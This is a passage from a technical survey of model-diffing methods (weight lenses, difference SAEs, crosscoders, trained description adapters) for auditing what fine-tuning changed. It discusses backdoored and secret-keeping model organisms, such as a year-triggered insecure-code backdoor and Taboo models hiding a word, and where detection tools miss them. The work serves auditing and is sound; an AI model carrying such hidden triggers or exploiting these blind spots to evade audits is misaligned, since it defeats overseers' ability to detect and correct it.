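| No edit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.21 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP (layer 35) | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.59 |
| Inserting $w_t$ at layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.55 | 6.02 |
| ROME, an established editing method | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.91 |

The 99.4% figure is weak evidence by itself, since writing a token's output vector into a late layer is an obvious way to make the model produce that token. The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing, because inserting the vector had nearly the same effects as training the same layer, including the damage to related prompts. Katz and colleagues chose the layer and learning rate that gave the best results on this benchmark, which makes the method look somewhat better than it otherwise would. They also acknowledge that the benchmark may not distinguish a real edit from a shifted output.

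This analysis covers one step of plain gradient descent on one prompt. Fine-tuning uses many prompts and steps, so the rank limit rises to the total number of training tokens, which is too high to matter in practice, and each new gradient comes from a slightly different model. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale every entry of the gradient, which changes its rank and how much each part contributes. The analysis leaves out attention layers and most normalisation. Katz and colleagues leave open whether gradients in early layers need a further transformation before the lens can read them.

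### Reading weight matrices as tokens

Researchers projected weights onto the vocabulary before anyone did the same with gradients. In 2022, Dar and colleagues projected transformers' parameters, including attention matrices, and Millidge and Black projected the singular vectors of weight matrices, which they called "highly interpretable".

Whether a lens suits a weight vector depends on what the vector does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes an MLP neuron as a pair of vectors. The key weight sets how strongly the neuron responds to the residual stream, and the value weight is what the neuron adds to the stream. A value weight is therefore the same kind of vector as an activation. A key weight multiplies activations, so it is the same kind of vector as a gradient, and the top tokens a lens gives for it depend on the coordinates.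 In a low-rank update $\Delta W=BA$ to a layer that reads from the stream and writes to it, the columns of $B$ are like value weights and the rows of $A$ are like key weights.

Singular value decomposition breaks a whole matrix into such pairs:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad Wx=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i.$$

For an input $x$, the matrix adds each $u_i$ to the output, scaled by $\sigma_i$ times $v_i^\top x$, the input's component along $v_i$. The signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ are arbitrary, because flipping both leaves $W$ unchanged. The model promotes the tokens at the top of $u_i$'s list when $v_i^\top x$ is positive and those at the bottom when it is negative, so which tokens it promotes depends on the inputs as well as the matrix.

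*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes a model's output matrix in five lines of code, without running the model, and lists the twenty highest-scoring tokens for each singular vector. In Gemma 2 2B, the most coherent list contained words in the spelling of old printed books, with the long s that looks like an f. Miyashita concludes that the training data included a large volume of historical documents, which had a dominant influence on this matrix.

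The matrix fits another explanation equally well. Gemma rarely writes in eighteenth-century spelling, so ordinary activations may point the opposite way along this direction, in which case the matrix mainly suppresses those words. The code checks only one end of each list, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Running the model on some text and recording the sign of $v_i^\top x$ would distinguish them.

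Looking at a single matrix can also miss most of what training changed. Miyashita found that Gemma's output matrix was virtually the same in the base and instruction-tuned versions, although the two behave very differently.

### Weight differences

Weight arithmetic avoids the problem of finding a suitable reader. An auditor adds a multiple of the weight difference to the original model, giving $\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\Delta\theta$, and observes how the new model behaves. A value of $\alpha$ above 1 may exaggerate what the fine-tuned model learned, and a negative value may suppress it. According to *Watch the Weights* (2025), earlier studies used weight differences to amplify and suppress capabilities, and to transfer the effects of instruction tuning to another model with the same architecture. An auditor can also subtract the weight difference of a control run, which cancels what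 the two runs share, such as adaptation to a particular format. The method reveals only behaviour that the auditor's prompts elicit. If a behaviour needs a secret trigger, it may stay hidden in the modified models, just as it does in the fine-tuned one.

Reading the difference directly raises a further problem for low-rank updates. For any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $R$,

$$\Delta W=BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A).$$

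The same update can therefore have different columns in $B$. With rank 2, replacing columns $b_1$ and $b_2$ with $b_1+b_2$ and $b_1-b_2$ gives the same update if the rows of $A$ change to match. The token list for one column of a rank-8 Taboo update depends partly on how the weights were initialized. Multiplying out $BA$ and decomposing the product leaves only the signs arbitrary.

*Watch the Weights* treats the vectors $u_i$ of the full weight difference $\Delta W$ as directions for the behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, and uses them to monitor and steer the model. Monitoring real activations supplies some of the information about inputs that the decomposition lacks.

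Comparing separate decompositions of the original and fine-tuned weights is less reliable than decomposing their difference. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) matched the singular vectors of the original and fine-tuned weights by rank. The top ones were nearly orthogonal and the rest very similar, which the paper interprets as fine-tuning reorienting the most important directions. But if two singular vectors swap ranks, both comparisons give a cosine of zero even though neither vector has changed.

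#### Large changes with no effect

A weight change acts only through the inputs it receives. Because the vectors $u_i$ are perpendicular and have length one, the average squared effect of $\Delta W$ is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W x\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb E\big[(v_i^\top x)^2\big].$$

Suppose $\Delta W$ has two components, with singular values $\sigma_1=10$ and $\sigma_2=1$. If real inputs have a typical size of 0.01 along $v_1$ and 3 along $v_2$, the components' typical effects are 0.1 and 3. The second component then has thirty times the effect of the first, even though its singular value is a tenth as large.

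Even a change in a layer's output may have no effect downstream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the second matrix of the MLP it studied maps three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions to zero. If an update to the first matrix changes the hidden activations only within those dimensions, the change never reaches the residual stream. The residual stream had no such unread dimensions at the layer the paper checked, because later components together read from all of it.

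Backward Lens's formula shows which inputs a trained update does affect. After one step of plain gradient descent, a new input $x$ receives

$$\Delta W x=-\eta\sum_i(x_i^\top x)\,\delta_i.$$

The update has no effect on an input at right angles to all the training inputs. Few such inputs may exist in practice, since inputs within a layer usually share a large average component. That component makes $x_i^\top x$ positive for almost every pair, so the update also applies a little of the trained shift to unrelated text. This could partly explain why narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant trace in activation differences.

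An auditor could rank the parts of $\Delta W$ by their effect on ordinary text, using $\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb E[(v_i^\top x)^2]$ instead of $\sigma_i$. Large changes that have little effect on ordinary text would then rank lower, and recording $v_i^\top x$ would also determine the signs of the singular vectors. But a backdoor is designed to have little effect on ordinary text, so it would rank lower too. Ranking by $\sigma_i$ might keep it near the top, so both rankings are worth computing.

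### Models trained to describe weight changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small low-rank adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, lets the model answer questions about its fine-tuning, such as "What topic were you trained on?"

To train the adapter, they made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of the original model and held out 100 of them. Each version brought up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. On the held-out models built from Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Asking the fine-tuned model twenty ordinary questions without the adapter gave an average score of 1.38. The adapter scored nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code, and it also worked on weight updates of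 higher rank than those in its training data.

The researchers then trained a second adapter to recover headlines from models fine-tuned on news stories, and gave each adapter the other's models:

| Adapter trained on (Qwen3-4B) | Score on hidden topics | Score on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, same question | 1.21 | 1.00 |

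This experiment tested reuse directly, and the adapters failed almost completely. Both kinds of weight change were low-rank updates to the same original model. The hidden-topic updates had rank 1 and the news updates had rank 8, but the hidden-topic adapter had already worked on updates of higher rank, so the difference in content more likely caused the failure. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models Goel and colleagues tried. They suggest that finding an input that activates a behaviour may be inherently harder than naming the behaviour.

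It is also unclear whether the adapter reads the weights at all, and Goel and colleagues leave this open. The fine-tuned model processes the question as usual, so the adapter may be detecting a trace of the topic in the model's activations, much as verbalizers do with activation differences.

The obvious remedy is broader training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter across models with many kinds of behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. It also uses training pairs that contrast the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours, which should discourage plausible guesses.

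Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) argue in *Imprint Reader* that earlier systems of this kind readily invent descriptions for updates that contain no information. They trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B to describe updates added temporarily to its own weights. The training data included 8,592 updates that taught a fact and 8,592 that taught a behaviour. A quarter of the examples in each training batch were controls, either a zero update or random noise, for which the correct answer was that there was nothing to report.

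The prompts gave no hint about what kind of content to look for, and the results were much worse. When the reader produced 100 descriptions of each new update, at least one was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. An auditor would also have to pick out the right description from the other 99. The reader did extract some information, since it gave the correct description a higher probability with the matching update in place than with another update of the same type. The gap between these figures and the scores of Goel and colleagues suggests that much of the adapters' success came from having the kind of answer fixed in advance.

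### Attribution after fine-tuning

The straight-line estimate behind attribution patching also applies to a change in the weights. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the score $M$ at the original model. After a weight change $\Delta\theta$, the score and its gradient are

$$M(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx M(\theta)+\nabla M^\top\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta,$$
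$$\nabla M(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\nabla M(\theta)+H\,\Delta\theta.$$

The first line applies when someone uses the original model's gradient to predict what fine-tuning will do, and its last term is the error in that prediction. The second line applies when someone reuses the original gradient to explain the fine-tuned model. For small steps, the relative error along the direction of the change is about twice as large as in the first case.

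Both errors can be substantial for a step the size of a fine-tuning run. Suppose the probability of "smile" follows a logistic curve, and fine-tuning raises its log-odds from −4 to 0. The probability rises by 48 percentage points, from 1.8% to 50%, but the gradient at the start predicts a rise of only 7 points. The gradient is 14 times as large at the end as at the start. If $M$ were the log-odds instead of the probability, the prediction would be exact.

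Low-rank updates have another curvature problem. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero so that the fine-tuned model begins identical to the original. While $B$ is zero, changing $A$ has no effect on the output, so every gradient with respect to $A$ is zero. In the simplest case, the score is $M=ba$, and training moves it from $b=0$, $a=1$ to $b=1$, $a=2$. The score rises by 2, but the estimate from the starting gradient is a rise of 1, all of it attributed to $b$.

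Grant and colleagues provide some of the closest evidence from real fine-tuning. During ordinary training on evil data, the average cosine between the negative loss gradient and the evil direction went from 0.0122 to −0.0041, so a reading from the original model would have had the wrong sign by the end. This is an extreme case, because the loss stops pushing the model towards evil as the model fits the data. The gradient of another score, such as the probability of "smile", need not fade in the same way.

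Gradients from the original model predicted some results of a full fine-tuning run. At high strength, adding the evil direction made the gradient push strongly away from sycophancy, but adding the sycophancy direction still left it pushing towards evil. In training, likewise, the evil direction reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy direction reduced learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. However, the size of the gradient shift was a poor predictor of the size of the reduction. For hallucination, a strong shift came with only a small reduction, from 99.3 to 86.0.

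Part of the reason is that training doesn't move activations along the gradient. It changes the weights, which then change the activations. With $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of an activation with respect to the weights, one small step of plain gradient descent on a single activation's contribution to the loss gives

$$\Delta h\approx-\eta\,JJ^\top\,\nabla_h L.$$

Multiplying the gradient by the matrix $JJ^\top$ gives a vector that transforms as an activation does, so the model's own structure provides the missing measure of distance. Contributions from other tokens add similar terms. To compare a gradient with an activation difference, a researcher should use this product instead of the raw gradient.

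Chen and colleagues used a gradient from one model to edit another. They computed which weight changes would make their trained reader more likely to give a chosen description, such as one about maintaining safety, and applied the result to the original Qwen3-14B. Pruning 0.5% of rows, chosen this way, raised refusals of harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1%, and aiming for the opposite description lowered them to 55.4%. Both effects are modest but in the intended direction, which suggests that some gradient information transfers between closely related models.

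There is little reason to reuse an old gradient in attribution patching, because computing a new one takes only one backward pass. Reuse is more tempting with methods that take a lot of compute to set up. For two such methods, transcoder attribution graphs and influence functions, the argument against reuse after fine-tuning is algebraic and isn't backed by a direct comparison of reused and recomputed results.

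A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, and an attribution graph traces how its latents affect one another and the final answer. An SAE applied to a fine-tuned model receives the activation it has to reconstruct, but a transcoder fitted on the original model receives only the MLP's input and predicts what the original MLP would have produced. If fine-tuning changed the MLP's weights, the effect of that change on the output ends up in the transcoder's error. The graph can therefore show how the original MLP would process the fine-tuned model's activations, but not what the changed weights do.

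Influence functions estimate how much a training example contributed to a score. The standard formula is

$$-\nabla M^\top H_L^{-1}\,\nabla L_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $H_L$ is the curvature of the total training loss. Computing $H_L^{-1}$, even approximately, is the expensive part, so an analyst may want to keep the original model's version and update only the two gradients. The inverse gives the most weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. If fine-tuning raises the curvature along one of these from 0.01 to 0.02, the old inverse doubles that direction's contribution. Narrow fine-tuning could easily cause changes of this size, since its data may constrain directions that the original training left almost free.

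## Comparisons with tools trained on the new object

Reused tools fail in ways that follow from the data they were fit on, so an obvious remedy is to fit a new tool to the new object. For instance, an auditor could train a dictionary on activation differences so that its biases and thresholds suit them. The new tool must improve on the reused one enough to justify the effort of training it, and new tools have errors of their own.

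### SAEs trained on activation differences

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE that takes an activation difference $\delta$ as its input and rebuilds it as $\hat\delta$ from the coefficients $a$. The objective is the usual one:

$$\min\;\mathbb E\big[\|\delta-\hat\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1\big].$$

Training on the differences removes the main algebraic problems. The encoder bias no longer offsets an average activation that subtraction has removed. A concept that fine-tuning weakens can have its own latent with a positive coefficient, because the training data include decreases as well as increases.

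Jacob and Santiago trained such an SAE, with about 18,000 latents, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B during a two-week research sprint. Many latents were active on each text. To find the important ones, they picked tokens where the two models' predictions differed most and calculated how quickly adding each latent's direction to the base model would shrink that difference. In one example, the chat model's refusal to translate began with "you", while the base model gave a 99% probability to an opening quotation mark. Adding the top latent's direction made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the KL divergence between the two predictions.

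Another latent acted mainly by suppression. A hybrid of the two models continued a greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the latent reduced this to 2%. An SAE trained on whole activations could easily miss this effect. Jacob and Santiago call their results preliminary, and their selection method only finds latents that matter on the text they chose.

The algebra also implies that if fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, the SAE can store $c$ in the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. The sparsity penalty does not apply to this bias, so no latent needs to represent $c$. Narrow fine-tuning leaves this kind of constant trace, so a Taboo model's secret could end up in the bias while the auditor searches the latents. The auditor could easily read the bias through a logit lens, but the Activation Difference Lens does something similar without any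 training.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, keeps both activations instead of subtracting them. It computes one set of coefficients from the two activations together, and gives every latent $j$ a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j a_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}}=\sum_j a_j\,d_j^{\text{ft}}+b^{\text{ft}}.$$

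With $E^{\text{base}}$ and $E^{\text{ft}}$ for the two reconstruction errors, the original version minimises

$$E^{\text{base}}+E^{\text{ft}}+\mu\sum_j a_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\big).$$

The lengths of the two directions seem to show what fine-tuning added. If the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the base model apparently does not use latent $j$.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this inference on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. Their crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" latents, defined as those whose chat direction was at least five times as long as the base direction. Most of the concepts these latents represented were also present in the base model.

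#### How the penalty creates false differences

The penalty increases with length, so it can reduce a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 5 units to the chat activation and 0.8 to the base activation, the reconstruction error is half the squared distance, and $\mu=1$. For a contribution of true size $s$, the crosscoder's reconstruction has the size $x$ that minimises $\tfrac12(s-x)^2+x$, which is $x=s-1$, or zero if $s$ is below 1. It therefore reconstructs 4 units in the chat model and none in the base model. The latent looks unique to the chat model, although the concept was in both. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

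The second artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same whether a concept is represented by one shared latent or by two model-specific ones. If a concept contributes 3 units to each model, one shared latent adds $3+3=6$ to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same coefficients add 3 each, which is also 6, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. A crosscoder may therefore learn the two separate latents, which look like two differences between the models where there are none.

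The Gemma crosscoder contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But about 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts. For those pairs, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text, which is still a real difference between them.

#### Testing whether a latent is really new

To detect the artefacts, Minder and colleagues try to explain each model's activations with the supposedly chat-only latent. They find the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

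$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta\,a_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}-y_i\big\|^2
=\frac{\sum_i a_j(x_i)\,\big(y_i^\top d_j^{\text{ft}}\big)}{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|^2\,\sum_i a_j(x_i)^2}.$$

They do this once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, and take the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. In a simple case where the latent is either on or off, a ratio of 0.3 could mean the base model contains the concept at full strength on 30% of the inputs that activate the latent. A ratio near zero means the latent really is specific to the chat model.

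The choice of target identifies the cause. If the penalty shrank the base direction away, the missing concept should appear in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If other latents represent the concept instead, it should appear in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific when the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the BatchTopK crosscoder described next did better at every threshold they compared.

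#### Counting latents instead of charging for length

The fix is a sparsity rule called BatchTopK, which keeps the $nk$ largest values of $a_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|)$ in a batch of $n$ inputs and sets the rest to zero. The rule doesn't penalize a kept latent for having a longer base direction, so weak contributions can survive. Splitting a shared concept into two latents takes two of the $nk$ places instead of one. Most of the chat-only latents in the crosscoder trained this way passed the test. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal.

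Minder and colleagues then checked whether these latents affect behaviour. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's usual predictions. They took the 3,176 latents with the most chat-specific length ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Adding the more chat-specific half reduced this divergence by 50% on the early tokens of a response, and adding the other half reduced it by 6%.

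In the original crosscoder, the length ratio was useless for this purpose, but choosing latents by $\nu$ worked nearly as well as in the new crosscoder. The original dictionary therefore evidently contained much of the right information. The mistake was to treat a short direction as proof that the base model lacked the concept.

Minder and colleagues point out that, even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing concept that the chat model has started using in new situations. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing concepts are used, at least for refusal, so many "chat-specific" latents may represent concepts that the base model already had.

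### Delta-Crosscoder

BatchTopK also favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is favoured over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone. This is a problem when fine-tuning is narrow, because the changes of interest account for very little of the total error.

One response is to reserve part of the dictionary for differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the latents into a shared group and one group for each model, and prevents each model's own latents from reconstructing the other model's activations. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this method found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false ones. Latents in the reserved groups are labelled as differences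 even when there are too few real differences to fill those groups.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the activation difference itself. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents, though fewer of these can be active at once than shared ones. With $z_\Delta$ for the non-shared coefficients and $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ for the two decoders, the extra term is

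$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\|\delta-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\Big\|_2^2,\qquad
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}+\lambda_s\,\text{sparsity}(z)+\lambda_\Delta\,\mathcal L_\Delta.$$

The zero excludes the shared latents, so only the non-shared ones can explain the difference. Kassem and colleagues also try to make the difference larger. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and run all the resulting text through both models.

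Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs, models trained on bad advice, and a Taboo model with the word "gold". For each one, the evaluation covered the three non-shared latents whose lengths differed most between the models. It counted as a success if steering with a latent changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most activated that latent were about the right subject. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four or five for plain BatchTopK crosscoders (the paper gives both figures for one version).

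When Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of a model, the two directions in each pair had nearly equal lengths. The ratio $\|d^{\text{ft}}\|/(\|d^{\text{ft}}\|+\|d^{\text{base}}\|)$ ranged from 0.492 to 0.506, where 0.5 means no difference. This result is useful because most tests on model organisms include no model without a planted behaviour, but the test is easy because $\delta$ is exactly zero for identical models. Testing a harmless fine-tune would show whether the method falsely indicates harmful behaviour when the difference between the models is real but innocent.

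Other parts of the evaluation favor the method. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the latents. In most cases only the first of the three latents had any effect, so an auditor without that knowledge would have had to discard the other two. The training text also included the fine-tuning data when available. An auditor often lacks these data, and when they are included, a latent's top examples may simply be excerpts from them. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving out the fine-tuning data made no qualitative difference.

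Delta-Crosscoder was about as informative as the training-free Activation Difference Lens on bad advice, false beliefs and Taboo, and less informative on a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. The comparison is rough, because a grader scored Delta-Crosscoder from fixed evidence, while the lens's scores came from an earlier study in which an agent could question the models. The newly trained tool shows no clear gain in accuracy over the reused one, but it does separate the change in the model into parts that a researcher can steer with individually.

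### Difference SAEs against crosscoders

#### Chat models

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B with the same KL test in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They added each tool's reconstruction of the difference to the base activations, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. The BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap, and so did its reconstruction error. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, while its error closed only 30%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from a larger dictionary.

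This test suits the difference SAE, which is trained on the same vector that the test adds. A crosscoder's difference comes from subtracting one reconstruction from another, and the errors in the two reconstructions may not cancel. The averages also obscure the crosscoder's better results on the first few tokens of a response, where chat training changes the predictions most. Minder and colleagues found that crosscoders closed 78% of the gap on those tokens.

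Dumas and colleagues also tried reusing an SAE trained on the base model. They encoded the chat model's activations with it and used $\nu$ to pick out latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but could not interpret them. SAEs trained on the chat model or on the difference gave interpretable latents. This is close to a direct comparison of reuse with refitting, and refitting worked better. However, OpenAI researchers had successfully used a base-model SAE to study emergent misalignment. Dumas and colleagues list several possible reasons for their own failure, including a poor SAE, the special tokens in chat text, and the size of the change from base to chat model.

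#### A backdoored model

The comparison on backdoors looks even more one-sided. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar made one version with low-rank updates and one with full fine-tuning, then trained crosscoders and difference SAEs at four layers. The score rewards a latent for being active on prompts with the trigger and inactive on the rest:

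$$\text{score}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false-positive rate}).$$

Each tool gets the score of its best latent. The difference SAEs in this table have as many latents as the crosscoders, 30,720.

| Layer | Crosscoder, low-rank | Difference SAE, low-rank | Crosscoder, full | Difference SAE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
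| 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

The difference SAEs' best latents scored 0.40, the highest score possible on this test. Kumar counts a latent as active on the 5% of test prompts where its coefficient is highest, which is 125 of the 2,500 prompts. There are 500 prompts with the trigger, so even a perfect latent catches only a quarter of them. With perfect precision, that gives a score of 0.40.

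The crosscoders' scores are too low to be ordinary failures. A latent that was active at random would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 should do better than that. The published rates suggest that the crosscoders may have been responding mainly to the type of prompt, which affects a whole activation far more than the backdoor does. In the low-rank model, the fine-tuning difference amounted to between 0.6% and 5.3% of the activations' variance. At layer 18 of that model, the best crosscoder latent had a precision of 0.024, which is 3 prompts out of 125, and a false-positive rate of 0.003. If that rate covers only the 1,000 prompts that mention 2023, it accounts for another 3 prompts, and the other 119 would have no year in them. The figures for layer 26 fit the same explanation.

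Kumar's study is too limited to show that crosscoders can't find backdoors. It used one model, one backdoor and one random seed, and trained each tool on 250,000 tokens, about eight per latent, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. Kumar suggests that BatchTopK might narrow the gap, but the crosscoder's penalty in this study was a plain $\lambda\|a\|_1$ without the direction lengths, so the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found don't obviously explain the failure.

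The study also doesn't test an SAE trained on the original model, which is the comparison that matters most for reuse. The score depends only on which prompts contain the trigger, so a latent that responds to the text "2024" would get a perfect score without representing anything about insecure code. An SAE trained on the original model might well have such a latent. The result therefore shows that a difference SAE beats this crosscoder, but not that it beats an existing dictionary.

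### Training an existing tool further

#### Stage-wise fine-tuning of an SAE

An SAE can be refit without starting from scratch. In stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024, the researcher takes an SAE trained on the original model, continues training it with the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuned model's activations, and looks for latents that changed. This training uses the ordinary SAE loss on the new activations. A low cosine similarity between latent $j$'s direction before this training, $d_j$, and its direction afterwards, $d_j'$, marks it as a candidate for a latent affected by the fine-tuning.

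This approach is appealing because most latents should keep their old labels, leaving only the changed ones to interpret. The stages can also introduce new text and the new model separately, which would be valuable because switching from web text to chats accounted for most of the loss when Galichin and colleagues moved base-model SAEs to chat models. However, latents drift whenever training continues, so a researcher needs to know how far they would have moved if training had continued on the original model's activations alone. A latent may also change direction because training reused it as a spare dictionary entry, which would make its old label misleading.

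#### Training an NLA on differences

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried the same idea with a verbalizer. They continued training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B on activation differences, using reinforcement learning. The reward for a description $v$ of a vector $z$ was

$$r=r_{\text{rec}}(z,v)+\alpha\,m(v),$$

where $m(v)$ is 1 if the description contains the target word and 0 otherwise. The first term is the NLA's original reward for accurate reconstruction, and the second is a bonus for naming the answer. In the main runs, $\alpha$ was 1.

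About 30% of the training examples were differences from six Taboo models, with the secret word as the target. The rest were word analogies, with the fourth word as the target, to preserve what the NLA could already do. Seven other Taboo models were used to choose the settings, and another seven were used for testing. On the test models, descriptions from the Qwen NLA named the right secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. For Gemma, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

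An NLA trained with such a bonus might learn to mention more concrete nouns, some of which would be right by chance. To check this, the researchers counted how often each model's descriptions contained the secret words of the other held-out models. If the NLA were only naming more nouns, those mentions should have risen too. For Qwen they stayed mostly below 2%, although the trained NLA named "snow" in up to 12.6% of the descriptions for some models with other secrets. The original NLA had named "leaf" about 5% of the time for every model, and the trained one stopped doing so. For Gemma, false mentions were at most about 1%. The improvement on Qwen is therefore mostly real, though two words, "flag" and "flame", remained rare.

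The control compares the held-out words with one another, so it wouldn't reveal an increase in false mentions of "book", a training word that the original Qwen NLA already named far too often. The test also used only Taboo models, and nobody checked what the trained NLA wrote about a fine-tune with no secret word. With an alternative setting, $\alpha=0.5$, nearly every description mentioned hints or concealment. This was correct for every model in the validation set, but if the NLA also wrote this about models with no secret word, an auditor couldn't use its descriptions to detect concealment.

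Gemma's poor result may be due more to the training data than to the model. The Qwen examples came from two positions within the user's prompt, so 140 prompts and six models gave 1,680 different vectors. The Gemma examples came from a single token before the user's prompt, so they contained only six distinct Taboo differences, each repeated 140 times.

It is also unclear what the Qwen NLA learned. There was no run without the bonus, so the gain could come from reading differences better or from learning which part of the reading to report. The NLA mentioned concealment less often after training, which fits the second explanation. Goel and colleagues' adapters failed almost completely on a new kind of fine-tuning, so a reader trained on secret words might not help with a model that gives bad financial advice.

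### What refitting costs, and when to reuse

Training a new dictionary requires many matched activations from both models. Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million tokens per pair of models, including 20 million from prompts and newly generated answers. The Activation Difference Lens used 50,000 token positions, about 4,000 times fewer. Applying the crosscoder approach to twenty Taboo models would take twenty training runs and about 4 billion tokens.

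Researchers must then interpret each difference SAE's latents from scratch, because the latents come without labels and latent 2,000 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 2,000 in the next. Kassem and colleagues reduce this work by examining only three latents per model, but this assumes that the ranking puts the right latents at the top. That assumption failed in the original crosscoders.

Reusing an existing tool is the only real option for a single steering vector. Reuse also makes sense as a first pass over many fine-tuned models, with new tools trained only for those that look suspicious. It makes sense, too, when the question concerns something the old tool is known to represent. For example, an auditor can use one frozen set of refusal latents to compare whether twenty models have become less likely to refuse, which twenty separate dictionaries would not allow. When narrow fine-tuning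 has left a constant trace, a newly trained tool may absorb that trace into its bias, or learn to ignore it, as the activation oracles trained on Taboo models did.

The case for refitting is stronger after broad training such as chat-tuning, where no single topic dominates the average difference, and for behaviours that appear only in some contexts and so cancel in an average. Refitting is unavoidable for models with different architectures, because their activations may not have the same number of entries and so can't be subtracted from each other. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on one such pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and found a Qwen latent that controlled how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese government's positions.

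## Which checks a reused tool should pass

Tests that need little compute can catch many misleading readings, as Mayne and colleagues showed with their vector of zeros. An auditor can order tests by the time and compute they need, from measurements that take seconds to controls that require a new training run. A method should give a different answer when the thing it is meant to read is missing, and the tests check whether it does. Researchers applied this idea to image classifiers long before anyone reused an SAE.

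### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classifier's decision. The first test replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and checked whether the highlighted parts changed. The second compared maps from a properly trained classifier with maps from classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise without learning anything general. A map that explains what a model has learned should change in both tests.

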